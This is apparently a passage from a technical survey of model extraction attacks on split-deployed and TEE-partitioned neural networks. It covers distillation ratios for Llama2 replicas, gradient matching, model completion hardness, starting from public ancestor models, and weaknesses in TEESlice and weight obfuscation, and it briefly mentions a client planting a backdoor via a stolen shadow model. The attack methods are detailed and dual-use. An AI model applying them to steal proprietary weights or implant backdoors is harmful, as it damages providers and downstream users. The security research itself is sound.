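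With 500,000 examples, the ratio for Llama2-7B rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, though the same increase in data barely helped an attacker facing a private bottom layer. It's hard to tell why the ratio rose, because Huang and colleagues also changed the mix of data. They added conversations about medicine and programming, worked mathematics problems, and 180,000 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The replica may have gained from the greater variety, or learned skills from the GPT answers that had nothing to do with the victim.

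If the number of passes stayed at five, the larger set also meant almost ten times as many updates, so the shorter runs may have stopped too early. FT-all used a learning rate of 0.00002, which suits small corrections to a trained model. The optimiser, AdamW, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, and the rate fell towards zero during training. Over 2,000 steps, a weight could therefore move by about 0.02, which is about the size of a typical random starting weight in a layer this wide. That leaves little room to turn a random layer into a useful one. But SEM used a learning rate more than seven times as high and did no better on the 70-billion-parameter model, so too little training can't be the whole explanation. All three variants used the same queries, so the choice of queries is another possible cause.

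### How to read a distillation ratio

A ratio of 77.9% overstates how much of the model the attacker stole, because a replica that has learned nothing still scores above 0%.

PIQA shows why. It asks how to do everyday physical tasks and offers two possible answers, so guessing gets half the questions right. Llama2-70B scored 80.69%. Huang and colleagues also attacked a version in which every layer was private, which meant training a whole random model on the 51,000 examples. That model scored 50.82%, no better than a coin toss, yet its distillation ratio is

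50.82 / 80.69 = 63%.

The useful part of the scale on this test therefore runs from about 63% to 100%. A ratio of 80% would mean a score of 64.6%, which is less than halfway from guessing to the original model's score.

Even a replica that writes gibberish gets such a score, because multiple-choice test software takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model has to write the answer itself. The original scored 53.15% and the model trained from scratch scored 0.03%.

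The average combines both kinds of test. It covers 17 scores from 16 benchmarks, because the reading test SQuAD counts twice. The replica that had learned nothing had an average ratio of about 48% on the eight tests with fixed options and practically zero on the other nine scores, which gives an average of 22.5% over all 17.

Each model has its own floor, and subtracting it gives a better measure of the theft. The last column below shows the share of the gap between the floor and the original that the replica closed.

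| Model | Ratio with the last layer private | Ratio with every layer private | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 22.6% | 71% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.6% | 82% |
| Llama2-7B, 500,000 examples | 96.9% | 25.6% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.7% | 66% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 22.3% | 86% |

The attacks look a little less impressive this way, but a provider who withholds only the last layer still loses most of the model.

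The floor is higher when the original model is weak. OPT-350M, which has 350 million parameters, scored 26.05% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. A model that had learned nothing scored 22.95%, or 88% of OPT-350M's score. Over all the benchmarks, OPT-350M's floor was 61%, so a ratio that would indicate partial theft from Llama2-70B indicates complete failure for OPT-350M.

The ratio also depends on how the scores are averaged. Huang and colleagues average the raw scores before dividing in their more detailed comparisons, including the one for OPT-350M. This gives more weight to tests with high scores, many of which are multiple-choice tests that reward guessing. For Llama2-7B, averaging first raises the floor from 25.6% to 31.4% with no change in the replica, so ratios calculated in different ways aren't directly comparable.

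### Which skills the replica recovers

The ratio also varies widely between skills, which a single average doesn't show. The clearest breakdown comes from an attack on Llama2-70B with its last two decoder layers private, where the ratio averaged about 75%. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Task | Original | Replica | Every layer private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | choose between two answers | 80.7 | 79.1 | 50.8 |
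| ARC-challenge | choose the answer to a science question | 53.2 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| MMLU | choose the answer to an exam question | 63.1 | 63.6 | 23.0 |
| TriviaQA | write a fact | 73.5 | 52.7 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | solve a mathematics problem | 53.2 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | write a program | 25.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 |
| SQuAD | give the exact answer from a passage | 51.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The replica nearly matched the original on multiple-choice questions but got only about half its score in mathematics and programming. One likely reason is that small errors add up over a long written solution, while a multiple-choice question only requires the right option to rank first. If the replica picked the same token as the original 99% of the time, it would reproduce a 100-token solution exactly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Its score would fall by less than that, because other solutions may also be correct.

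The result for SQuAD probably has another cause. On a second measure, which gives credit for overlapping words, the replica scored 35.6% against the original's 67.4%. Its answers often contained at least part of the correct answer but hardly ever matched it exactly. Phi-2 had the same problem when its last two layers were private. Training on Alpaca's answers may have led the replicas to reply in sentences such as "The answer is Paris", which doesn't count as an exact match for "Paris".

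On MMLU, the replica scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference is too small to mean much. Half of the attack's training examples were MMLU-style questions, so some of the replica's score may come from practice with the format rather than from copying the original.

With one private layer instead of two, Llama2-70B's replica had ratios between 98% and 99.3% on PIQA, both ARC tests and WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Its overall average was 77.9%, so the other 13 scores must average about 71%. Huang and colleagues describe their replicas as functionally equivalent to the victim. That is fair for those four tests but too strong for the 70-billion-parameter replica as a whole, which is far from functionally equivalent in the strict sense. The description fits the Llama2-7B replica trained on 500,000 examples much better.

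How much the missing skills matter depends on what the attacker wants to use the replacement for. An attacker who wants to sort documents may need a model that does little more than choose well between options, while a programming assistant would need longer training on more code.

### What gradients add

In split training, the error signal travels backwards through the private layers, and the gradients that reach the user's machine can be very informative.

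Suppose the private layers are in the middle. In a backward pass, the user's machine sends the server a vector g, which describes how the error would change with each number the private layers returned. The server sends back Jᵀg, where J is the table of slopes of the private layers. The entry in row i and column j of J is the change in output i per unit of change in input j. Take private layers with two inputs and two outputs, and at some hidden state let

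J = [2, 0; 1, 3].

An honest user computes g from the training data, but an attacker can make it up. If the attacker sends g = (1, 0), the server returns (2, 0), the first row of J. For g = (0, 1), it returns (1, 3), the second row.

If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, one backward pass gives the attacker 4,096 slopes, one for each number. To measure them with forward queries alone, the attacker would have to nudge each number separately, and rounding could hide the small changes in the output. Gradients could therefore help an attacker solve for the weights as well as train a substitute.

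If the private layers are at the top, the server may also compute the loss. The user then sends hidden states and the correct label, and gets back a gradient but no prediction. If the private part is a single matrix W, the gradients still reveal it almost completely. Suppose W has one row for each label, and a softmax turns its outputs into probabilities. The gradient for a hidden state with label y is the average of all the rows of W, weighted by their probabilities, minus row y. The attacker can send the same hidden state with two different labels and subtract one gradient from the other. The average cancels, leaving the difference between two rows. If the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), the gradient for the first label minus the gradient for the second is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Four queries, one for each label, give all the differences between the rows. As when a server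 returns probabilities, the only thing left unknown is a shift common to every row, which doesn't affect the predictions.

Exact recovery gets harder with more private layers. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Milli and colleagues on networks with two layers of weights and ReLU neurons. An attacker can use gradients alone to find each neuron's weights up to their sign, but needs predictions to determine the sign. The same ambiguity complicated the exact attacks on deeper ReLU networks.

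### Gradient matching

Since they couldn't rely on exact recovery, Li and colleagues trained a substitute. One of their methods makes the substitute produce the same gradients as the server:

1. Run an image x through the public layers, send the result to the server with a label y, and record the gradient that comes back.
2. Repeat with the other labels, including wrong ones. As with the single matrix, each label reveals something different.
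3. Run the same image and label through the substitute, and calculate the gradient it would have returned.
4. Carry both gradients back through the public layers to the image, and take the squared difference between them as the loss.
5. Adjust the substitute's weights to reduce this loss, and continue with other images and labels.

If V is the server's part of the model, S the substitute, C the public layers and ℓ the classification loss, the attacker minimises

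‖∇ₓ ℓ(S(C(x)), y) − ∇ₓ ℓ(V(C(x)), y)‖².

Gradient matching relies on the fact that two smooth functions with the same slope everywhere can differ only by a constant. In practice, the attacker sees slopes at a limited number of points, and training may not find a substitute that fits them. The method is also slow, because computing how a gradient changes with the weights takes second derivatives. In one comparison on a single graphics card, training the substitute by gradient matching took 92 minutes, while ordinary training took about five minutes.

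### Extraction from split federated learning

Li and colleagues designed these attacks for split federated learning, in which many clients train one model together with a server. In 2023 they knew of no earlier comprehensive study of model extraction in this setting. They mainly attacked VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

In all five attacks, the attacker kept the public layers as a starting point and trained a randomly initialized substitute for the server's layers. The table compares the accuracy of the copies when the victim model was already trained and the clients were only fine-tuning it. The victim's own accuracy was 91.9%.

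| Attack | Attacker's data | Use of gradients | 2 private layers | 5 private layers | 8 private layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | noise | shape noise into examples of each class | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| GAN-ME | noise | train a network that generates such examples | 91.9% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| GM-ME | similar images | gradient matching | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% |
| Train-ME | 1,000 training images | none | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
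| SoftTrain-ME | 1,000 training images | estimate how similar the classes are | 92.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Guessing gives 10% here, so gradient matching learned almost nothing when eight layers were private. With two private layers, it made the most faithful copy, which agreed with the victim on 99.87% of test images. In the attacks that used noise, the attacker repeatedly changed a random image until the server's gradients showed that the loss for a chosen class was small, then used the result as a training example for that class. The images weren't recognizable, but they were good enough to train a substitute for a few layers.

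Real training data helped the attacker more than gradients did when five or eight layers were private. An attacker who ignored the public layers and trained all 11 layers on 1,000 images reached 49.6% accuracy. Using the public layers as well raised this to 90.8% when five layers were private, with no help from the server. But the images had to cover the classes reasonably well. With five private layers, accuracy was 88.9% when the attacker had images from five of the ten classes and 46.8% when the images came from a single class.

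These results come from a server whose weights barely changed. When the clients trained the model from scratch, the server's weights kept moving, so the gradients an attacker collected were soon out of date. The gradient attacks did much worse, even though the attacker waited until the last fifth of training. With five private layers, Craft-ME reached 35.6%, GAN-ME 40.0% and gradient matching 12.1%. Li and colleagues write that such attacks still reached about 86% with five private layers, but their detailed results give that figure for two. Ordinary training on 5,000 real images was hardly affected, at 89.9%. The gradient attacks also lowered the victim model's accuracy by two to three percentage points, because the server learned from the attacker's meaningless images. That drop might alert a provider.

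The number of private layers that gradient matching could copy also depended on the victim. Against MobileNetV2, another image classifier, it reached 91.9% accuracy with five blocks of layers private, compared with the original's 93.8%. When VGG-11 had 100 classes instead of ten, the original scored 68.6%, while the copy scored 57.9% with four private layers and 1.3% with five, which is close to guessing. Gradient matching was also sensitive to the substitute's design. With a tenth of the usual queries and five private layers, it reached 65.8% if the substitute had exactly the same architecture as the server's part. Adding a layer, removing one, or changing their width cut this to between 11% and 18%. The same changes shifted accuracy by less than one point for an attacker who trained on real images.

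For language models, these experiments are mostly of historical interest, partly because the server revealed much less than it would in a working split deployment. When Li and colleagues let the attacker see predictions, existing extraction methods succeeded even with many private layers, so they recommended blocking predictions. A provider can do this during training, but a finished language model has to return answers to be useful. Gradients matter most for a provider who lets customers fine-tune the public layers while the private ones stay frozen, because frozen layers give the consistent gradients that the attacks needed.

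### Attacks from the server's side

A year before that work, *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) reversed the roles, with the server stealing the client's layers. This is harder in one respect, because the server sees the hidden states those layers return but not their inputs. All it knows about the layers themselves is their architecture. The attack starts with a guessed input and guessed weights, then alternates between adjusting the input to match the observed hidden state with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with the input fixed.

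On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the copy reached 97.5% accuracy when the client had one layer, 93.8% with three and 63.3% with six, compared with 98% for the original. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 58.0%, 55.2% and 18.5%, compared with 71%. Outputs alone were enough to copy a few layers of a simple model. An attacker trying to copy the private bottom layers of a language model has an advantage, because the input tokens came from the attacker's own machine.

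Erdoğan and colleagues also used gradients to infer labels. If the client keeps only the last layer, the server can create a copy of that layer with random weights, calculate the gradient for each possible label, and pick the label whose gradient is closest to the one the client sent. This identified the labels perfectly, and the server could then train its own last layer on them.

Later research on split learning has paid a lot of attention to other dangers. The survey *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) lists the confidentiality of each party's model among the goals of split learning. But its comparison with earlier surveys groups the attacks under model inversion (recovering inputs), inference, backdoors and poisoning, with no separate heading for model extraction. In some of the work it describes, stealing a model is a step towards sabotage. In "Steal, Finetune and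 Implant", a framework by Yu and colleagues, a malicious client builds a shadow model and uses it to plant a backdoor, so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input.

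## Retraining the missing layers without the server's help

An attacker with suitable training data can rebuild the model without querying the server. The attacker copies the public layers, replaces the private ones with randomly initialised layers of the same design, and trains on the data until the model works again. The provider can't detect or block this because no query reaches its server. Li and colleagues' results with real training images suggested that this can work. Whether a split protects the provider's investment depends on how much cheaper this retraining is than training a whole model from scratch.

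### Model completion

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) named the attacker's task "model completion" in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*. They wanted to let several parties own a model jointly, so that nobody could train or run it without everyone's consent. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest, so every training step needs both of them.

Cryptography could enforce the same arrangement more strictly, but it is much slower. By the cited estimates, homomorphic encryption made each multiplication over 1,000 times slower, and secure multiparty computation, in which the parties calculate with numbers they have divided into meaningless shares, made it over 24 times slower. Splitting adds little computation, but it protects the model only if Alice and Bob can't easily replace each other's layers.

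To find out how cheaply they could, Martic and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who has every weight except the missing ones, plus all the original training data. For an agent that learns by playing games, the attacker has the game simulator instead. They measured the attacker's cost as a fraction of the original cost:

MC-hardness(α) = inf E[C′(ℓ_α) / C(ℓ_α)].

Here C(ℓ) is the number of steps the original training took to bring the test loss down to ℓ, and C′(ℓ) is the number of steps that retraining takes. E is the average over random differences between runs, and inf means that the attacker uses the fastest retraining method available. The target is

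ℓ_α = αℓ* + (1 − α)L₀,

where L₀ is the loss of the untrained model and ℓ* is the lowest loss the original training reached. With α = 1 the attacker has to match the original's best result, and with α = 0.5 the attacker only has to get halfway there from an untrained model.

The measure can't be negative because step counts can't be, and it shouldn't exceed 1 because an attacker can always discard the public layers and repeat the original training, which takes equally long on average.

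Suppose an untrained classifier gets every image wrong and the trained one gets 40% wrong. For α = 0.9, the target error rate is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 46%.

| Target | Error rate | Original training | Fastest retraining | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 40% | 100,000 steps | 40,000 steps | 0.4 |
| α = 0.9 | 46% | 50,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 0.1 |
| α = 0.5 | 70% | 2,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 0.5 |

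The easiest target has the highest hardness here, although the attacker reaches it in only 1,000 steps. This is because hardness is relative to the time the original model took to reach the same target, not to the length of the whole training run. A hardness of 0.5 for a poor replica may therefore represent very little training.

### Four ways to retrain

Martic and colleagues tried four methods:

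- **Joint retraining** updates the new layer and the public layers together, as in Huang and colleagues' FT-all.
- **Frozen retraining** updates only the new layer, as in FT-closed.
- **Overparametrisation** puts a larger module in the gap, because networks with spare weights often learn faster.
- **A different initialisation** draws the new layer's random starting weights from another distribution.

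They used the first two on every model and the last two only on A3C, a game-playing agent. Larger modules did worse than a layer of the original design and often never recovered full performance. Changing the distribution of the starting weights made no significant difference.

### Image classifiers

Martic and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then reset one layer or small block at a time and retrained. AlexNet has eight layers with weights, while ResNet50 has 50 layers and residual connections, which transformers also use. The table gives the range of average hardness across the parts they reset, with three runs for each.

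| Target | AlexNet, joint | AlexNet, frozen | ResNet50, joint | ResNet50, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.39–0.59 | 1.00 | 0.34–0.37 | 1.00 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.04–0.40 | 0.02–0.15 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.08–0.23 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.01–0.08 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.21–1.00 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.02–0.10 |

Full recovery took about 40% of the original steps in both networks. The 0.59 for AlexNet comes from its first layer, where two runs needed just under 40% and the third scored 1.00.

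Partial recovery took far fewer training steps, especially for ResNet50. With the public layers frozen, an attacker could get 90% of the way to its best result in 2% to 15% of the steps the original took to get that far. This is a serious problem for a provider trying to prevent misuse, but less so for one whose customers will pay for the last 10%.

Martic and colleagues suggest that residual networks are easier to complete because each layer adds to the features it receives instead of replacing them, which spreads the useful information over many layers. In an experiment that supports this, they reset the first block in ResNet50's last section, and joint retraining to α = 0.9 had a hardness of 0.40. Keeping the weights on the block's skip connection reduced the hardness to 0.19 but made no difference to full recovery. They couldn't explain why this block was so much harder than the others.

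### Learning rates and the 40% figure

The 40% figure probably reflects the retraining schedule more than the missing layers. Training usually starts with a high learning rate, which makes large changes to the weights, and cuts it at set times. Each cut tends to bring a sudden improvement. The first cut came after 60,000 batches of images in AlexNet's original training and after 30,000 in its retraining. For α = 0.9, the hardness of joint retraining was 0.50 for every layer in every run. The obvious explanation is that the original and the replica both passed the target just after their first cut, which would make the hardness 30,000 / 60,000.

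Full recovery shows the same pattern. If the original networks performed best near the end of training, AlexNet's replicas caught up after roughly 47,000 batches and ResNet50's after roughly 21,000, shortly after the scheduled learning rate cuts at 45,000 and 20,000. This would also explain why full recovery of ResNet50 took almost the same amount of retraining whichever layer was missing. An attacker who cut the learning rate sooner might have finished sooner, though cutting it too soon can leave a network stuck at a worse result.

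Frozen retraining can in principle restore the trained model exactly, because the original missing weights fit the frozen layers. A hardness of 1.00 therefore means that training didn't find a solution in time, not that none exists. The target for α = 1 is slightly unfair because it's the best result at any point in the original training, whereas the attacker holds public layers from the end of it. If the model had got a little worse by then, even a perfect copy of the missing layer would miss the target.

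### Game-playing agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the results of its own actions, so an agent with a missing layer plays badly and collects poor data. A classifier doesn't have this problem because its training data doesn't depend on the state of the network. Martic and colleagues therefore expected agents to be harder to complete than classifiers, and tested three agents.

A3C learned 44 Atari games, with a separate agent for each game. The table gives the average hardness of full recovery over ten runs.

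| Missing layer, from bottom to top | Weights | Joint | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 8,192 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Second convolutional layer | 32,768 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Third convolutional layer | 36,864 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Fully connected layer | 1,179,648 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Policy head | 9,216 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Value head | 512 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The lower layers were clearly harder to replace. Every layer above a reset layer receives meaningless input at first, and in joint retraining the resulting errors may spoil weights that were correct. Freezing the public layers prevents that damage, which may be why it helped most with the two lowest layers. (The paper's text places the advantage of freezing in the layers from the third upwards, but its tables show it in the first two.)

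The measure can be far from the work an attacker must do, as with the value head. This layer estimates how well a game is going, which A3C needs for learning but not for choosing moves. An attacker who lacked only the value head could play at full strength without retraining.

The second agent, Rainbow, stores its last million experiences in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Each experience records what the agent saw, what it did, the reward, and what it saw next. Martic and colleagues reset each of Rainbow's three convolutional layers, once with the buffer emptied and once with the trained agent's experiences still in it. In joint retraining, the average hardness of full recovery over 54 games was:

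| Missing layer | Buffer emptied | Buffer kept |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Third convolutional layer | 0.71 | 0.40 |

With the old experiences, two of the three layers were about as easy to replace as a layer of AlexNet. The third agent, IMPALA, learned 28 tasks in a 3D game world. Its averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, but individual runs ranged from 0.22 to 0.84, which is too much variation to compare its layers.

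Martic and colleagues conclude that agents are harder to complete than classifiers. The results for Rainbow with an emptied replay buffer and for A3C's two lowest layers support this. The results for A3C's other layers don't, since replacing them was no harder than replacing a layer of AlexNet.

### Which layer is missing and how big it is

The strong advantage of keeping bottom layers private in A3C hardly appeared in the other models. Rainbow's first layer was somewhat harder than the next two when the buffer was full and no harder when it was empty. In AlexNet, the hardness at α = 0.8 fell from 0.21 in the first convolutional layer to 0.08 in the fifth, then rose to 0.23 in the second fully connected layer. In ResNet50, later layers tended to be harder. With frozen public layers and α = 0.9, its first layer had a hardness of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the block in its last section and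 0.10 for the final layer. These four models don't give providers a general rule for where to put private layers, and later experiments on language models are a better guide.

The number of missing weights had surprisingly little effect on how hard a layer was to replace. A3C's first layer has less than 1% of the agent's weights but was the hardest to replace, while the fully connected layer has 93% and was fairly easy. Martic and colleagues also built a wide and a narrow AlexNet, with 54.7 million and 7.5 million weights, and found no significant difference in hardness.

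These experiments each removed a single layer or a small block, so a provider may still gain by withholding more layers. When Li and colleagues retrained VGG-11 on real images, the copy was much less accurate with eight private layers than with five. The 2018 results suggest only that widening one private layer doesn't make it much safer.

They also apply only to whole layers. Martic and colleagues expected a model missing a few weights from every layer to be easy to complete. Dropout, a common training method that switches off random neurons, already makes networks robust to such gaps.

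### Why the attacker's cost could be lower

The formula uses the fastest possible retraining method, and nobody can try them all. Any method that works gives an upper bound on the hardness, since a faster one could only lower it. Martic and colleagues say that much faster methods probably exist. Eight years of progress in training methods make that more likely, but the same progress also speeds up training from scratch, so the ratio may have changed less than the retraining time.

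But the bound holds only for an attacker who has all the training data. Companies rarely publish the data behind their commercial language models, and an attacker with worse data may need more steps or never match the original model's performance.

An attacker who can also query the server can make retraining easier in several ways. Martic and colleagues mention using hidden states recorded earlier and slipping chosen examples into the training data. Recorded hidden states would allow an attack like Huang and colleagues' SEM. The attacker can also use the server's answers to label data for which they have no correct answers.

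If the split model is an agent, the attacker could run the complete model and record its play in a replay buffer. For Rainbow, this might lower the hardness from about 0.7 to between 0.4 and 0.5. The same method could also help with language models that learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning, because the victim model's solutions would spare the attacker much of the trial and error.

### How much data the public layers save

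Many attackers will run short of data before they run short of computing power. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, measured how many labelled images an attacker needs to finish a partly stolen network. They studied power analysis, in which an attacker with physical access to a device works out secret numbers from its power consumption. The attacker tries many values for each weight in turn and keeps the one that best predicts the measurements.

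The attack recovers layers in order, starting from the input, and errors in one layer make the next harder to recover. Even in simulations with no measurement noise, the number of measurements needed grew roughly exponentially with depth. Matching the accuracy of an eight-layer network took 5,000 measured runs, and matching VGG-11's took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, 200,000 runs and over $5,000 of computing weren't enough.

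An attacker can tell roughly where the recovery breaks down, because the best guess for each weight stops standing out from the other guesses. Qaiss and colleagues therefore kept the layers below that point, reset the ones above it and trained the network on up to 50,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10. They counted how many images it took to come within 1.1 percentage points of the victim's accuracy, which was 84.5% for the eight-layer network and just under 93% for the other two. In all three networks, keeping more of the original layers substantially reduced the number of images needed.

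Replicas that kept more original layers were also more useful for preparing a further attack. Qaiss and colleagues used replicas to find small changes to images that cause misclassification, and more of the changes found with these replicas also worked on the victim model. A replica trained from scratch can be just as accurate but make different mistakes from the victim, so keeping original layers can help the attacker even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

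On a real device, an attacker would struggle to get even this head start through power analysis. With realistic noise and 12.24 million simulated runs, the attack recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, and under 2% of those in the second. But in a split deployment, the provider gives the attacker exact copies of the public layers. If the top layers are private, the attacker starts from the same point as Qaiss and colleagues' retraining.

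### Language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 test on a language model. Long and colleagues came close by describing an attacker who keeps the known layers fixed and trains the missing ones, but they didn't measure that attack. They define an excludability ratio, which divides the computing an attacker needs for an equivalent model by the computing used in the original training. In their experiments, the attacker had every layer, but in mismatched coordinates, and repairing a model with a billion parameters took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch.

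Huang and colleagues' text-based attacks may be the best evidence available, if they didn't use the victim's answers. Their attack on Llama2-70B's last layer recovered most of the model's benchmark performance. Even at 500 tokens per example, it processed only about 77 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2. Partial recovery clearly took very little training, but this comparison doesn't measure how hard recovery is, because nobody knows how early in its own training Llama 2 reached the same scores.

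Research on unreliable computers suggests a better starting point than random weights. When people train a model on rented or volunteered machines, a machine can drop out and take its layers with it. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, replaced the lost layers with a weighted average of the layers on either side:

W = (aW₋ + bW₊) / (a + b),

where W₋ and W₊ are the weights of the neighbouring groups of layers. The numbers a and b are the squared sizes of those groups' latest gradients, so the group that is still changing most counts for more. In a model with 500 million parameters, resetting the lost layers to random weights gave the worst results, copying the previous group was much better, and averaging the two neighbours was best.

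Blagoev and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which each group of layers had a 16% chance of being lost every hour. After 30,000 steps, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 17.59, compared with 16.07 for a model that had lost no layers. An attacker who lacks a few middle layers could also fill the gap by averaging the neighbouring layers, which takes almost no computation. Martic and colleagues didn't try this. It might help less against a finished model, because Blagoev and colleagues' models were still learning when they lost layers, so the surrounding layers could adapt. Averaging also can't replace the first or last group, because each has only one neighbour.

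Pretrained layers can be useful even in a model with a different design. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) compared two models that run some of their layers repeatedly, one initialized with layers from Llama and the other with random weights. After 120 billion tokens of training, the model initialized from Llama had better benchmark results. Extending the two loss curves suggested that the randomly initialized model would need about 950 billion tokens to catch up, and probably more, because the curves hadn't yet straightened out.

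## Starting from a public relative of the model

Many providers build a private model by fine-tuning a published one, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker who knows which model they started from can replace the missing private layers with the corresponding published layers instead of random weights.

The provider's version of a weight matrix is W = W₀ + E, where W₀ is the published version and E is the change that fine-tuning made. The attacker can download W₀, so only E is missing, and E is usually small. The published layers also work reasonably well with the layers around them, so the attacker begins with a working model.

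E may contain far fewer unknowns than W. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with modest computing resources, restricts E to the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a LoRA rank of 16, E depends on at most 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, while W has 16.8 million. If the provider hasn't fine-tuned the model, as with Untukmu.AI's use of Llama, E is zero.

This head start also makes it easy to overstate a theft. A replica that fills the gap with published layers could have a high distillation ratio on general benchmarks before the attacker has taken anything from the provider. The baseline to subtract is therefore the published model's score, and the most informative tests are those on which fine-tuning improved that score.

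Finding the ancestor is usually easy. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes an attack that reads another user's data from a shared graphics card, summarises each layer by its mean, standard deviation and share of zeros. Across four families of models with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned versions matched their family with a similarity above 0.99, while versions of Llama 2 scored no higher than 0.29 against the other three families. In split deployment the attacker doesn't need such statistics, because they can compare the public layers directly with published weights.

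### TEE partitions against an attacker with a public model

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five designs that keep part of an image classifier inside a TEE. The attacker downloaded a public model with the same architecture, overwrote its weights with those the provider had exposed, and trained the result on the victim's answers. The victim returned only labels, and the attacker used fewer queries than 1% of the training set's size, or under 500 for CIFAR-10. A comparison attacker used the same public model and queries against a fully shielded victim, which exposed no weights to copy.

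The last column below gives the accuracy of the stolen copies as a multiple of that baseline, averaged over three classifiers and four datasets.

| Design | What the TEE protects | Copy's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers, and the key to scrambled weights outside | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| Serdab | first four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
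| DarkneTZ | last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| Magnitude | largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | a random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| TEESlice | small modules trained separately | 31.4% | 1.23 |
| Full shielding | everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

The five older designs gave little protection. The papers that introduced DarkneTZ and Magnitude had reported better results, but against attackers who didn't start from a public model.

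The multiples look large partly because the baseline attack was weak. With ten classes, 19.9% is only about twice the accuracy of guessing. On a four-class face dataset, the baseline attack on ResNet18 reached 45.4%, so giving the attacker the whole model only doubled its accuracy.

Moving more of the model into the TEE helped, but the four adjustable designs had to shield between 82% and 95% of the computation on average to bring the attacks down to the baseline. The amount needed was also hard to predict. When the TEE held AlexNet's upper layers, shielding 39% of the computation was enough on two datasets, while the other two required shielding all of it.

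### Separating the private part before training

Zhang and colleagues blame the order in which providers work. If a provider fine-tunes a model first and splits it afterwards, private data has already changed weights throughout the model, so the exposed layers carry private information wherever the split falls. TEESlice, their remedy, reverses the order:

1. Take a published model and freeze its weights.
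2. Add small trainable modules, called slices, that connect nearby layers.
3. Train only the slices on the private data.
4. Remove the least important slices and retrain, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.
5. Run the remaining slices in the TEE and the frozen model's heavy calculations on the graphics processor.

The weights that TEESlice exposes are already public. The TEE did about 5% of the computation on average, and on a desktop computer TEESlice ran about 18 times faster than a model kept entirely in the TEE. TEESlice also protected BART, a small language model, about as well as full shielding did. Over three tasks, stolen copies averaged 55.5% accuracy with TEESlice, 56.1% with full shielding and 81.5% with no protection.

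Even with the public part frozen, an attacker could copy the slices by distillation if the graphics processor received unmasked hidden states. TEESlice therefore adds a random mask r to each hidden state h before sending it out. Ignoring rounding, the processor returns g(h + r), where g is a linear layer, and the TEE subtracts g(r), which it already has, to get g(h). In an ordinary split deployment, the user's machine receives the hidden states unmasked, so TEESlice's results don't apply there.

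*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to large language models, using LoRA to keep the private part small. It reports the same protection as shielding the whole model, with about a tenth of the computation. Masking matters even more here because a LoRA module on its own is linear. An attacker who saw its inputs and outputs could solve for it as easily as for a private final matrix.

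The mask also has to be new every time, and calculating g(r) for each new mask takes as much work as running the layer. The provider can calculate these values in advance, but a busy device may use them up. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacks a design for language models that draws its masks from a fixed, precomputed set. The attack recovers the secret orderings of the weights one layer at a time until the whole model leaks.

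### Scrambled weights

Weight obfuscation is riskier than TEESlice because it gives the graphics processor the private weights in scrambled form. For an input X and a private matrix W, the processor holds a scrambled matrix W̃ and returns XW̃, which the TEE converts to XW. The conversion must take much less work than calculating XW, or there would be no reason to use the graphics processor.

That requirement rules out most strong scrambles. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that seven published schemes rely on just four operations: reordering the columns of W, rescaling them, changing a few entries, and adding a low-rank matrix (one built from a few directions). Six of the seven use only one operation.

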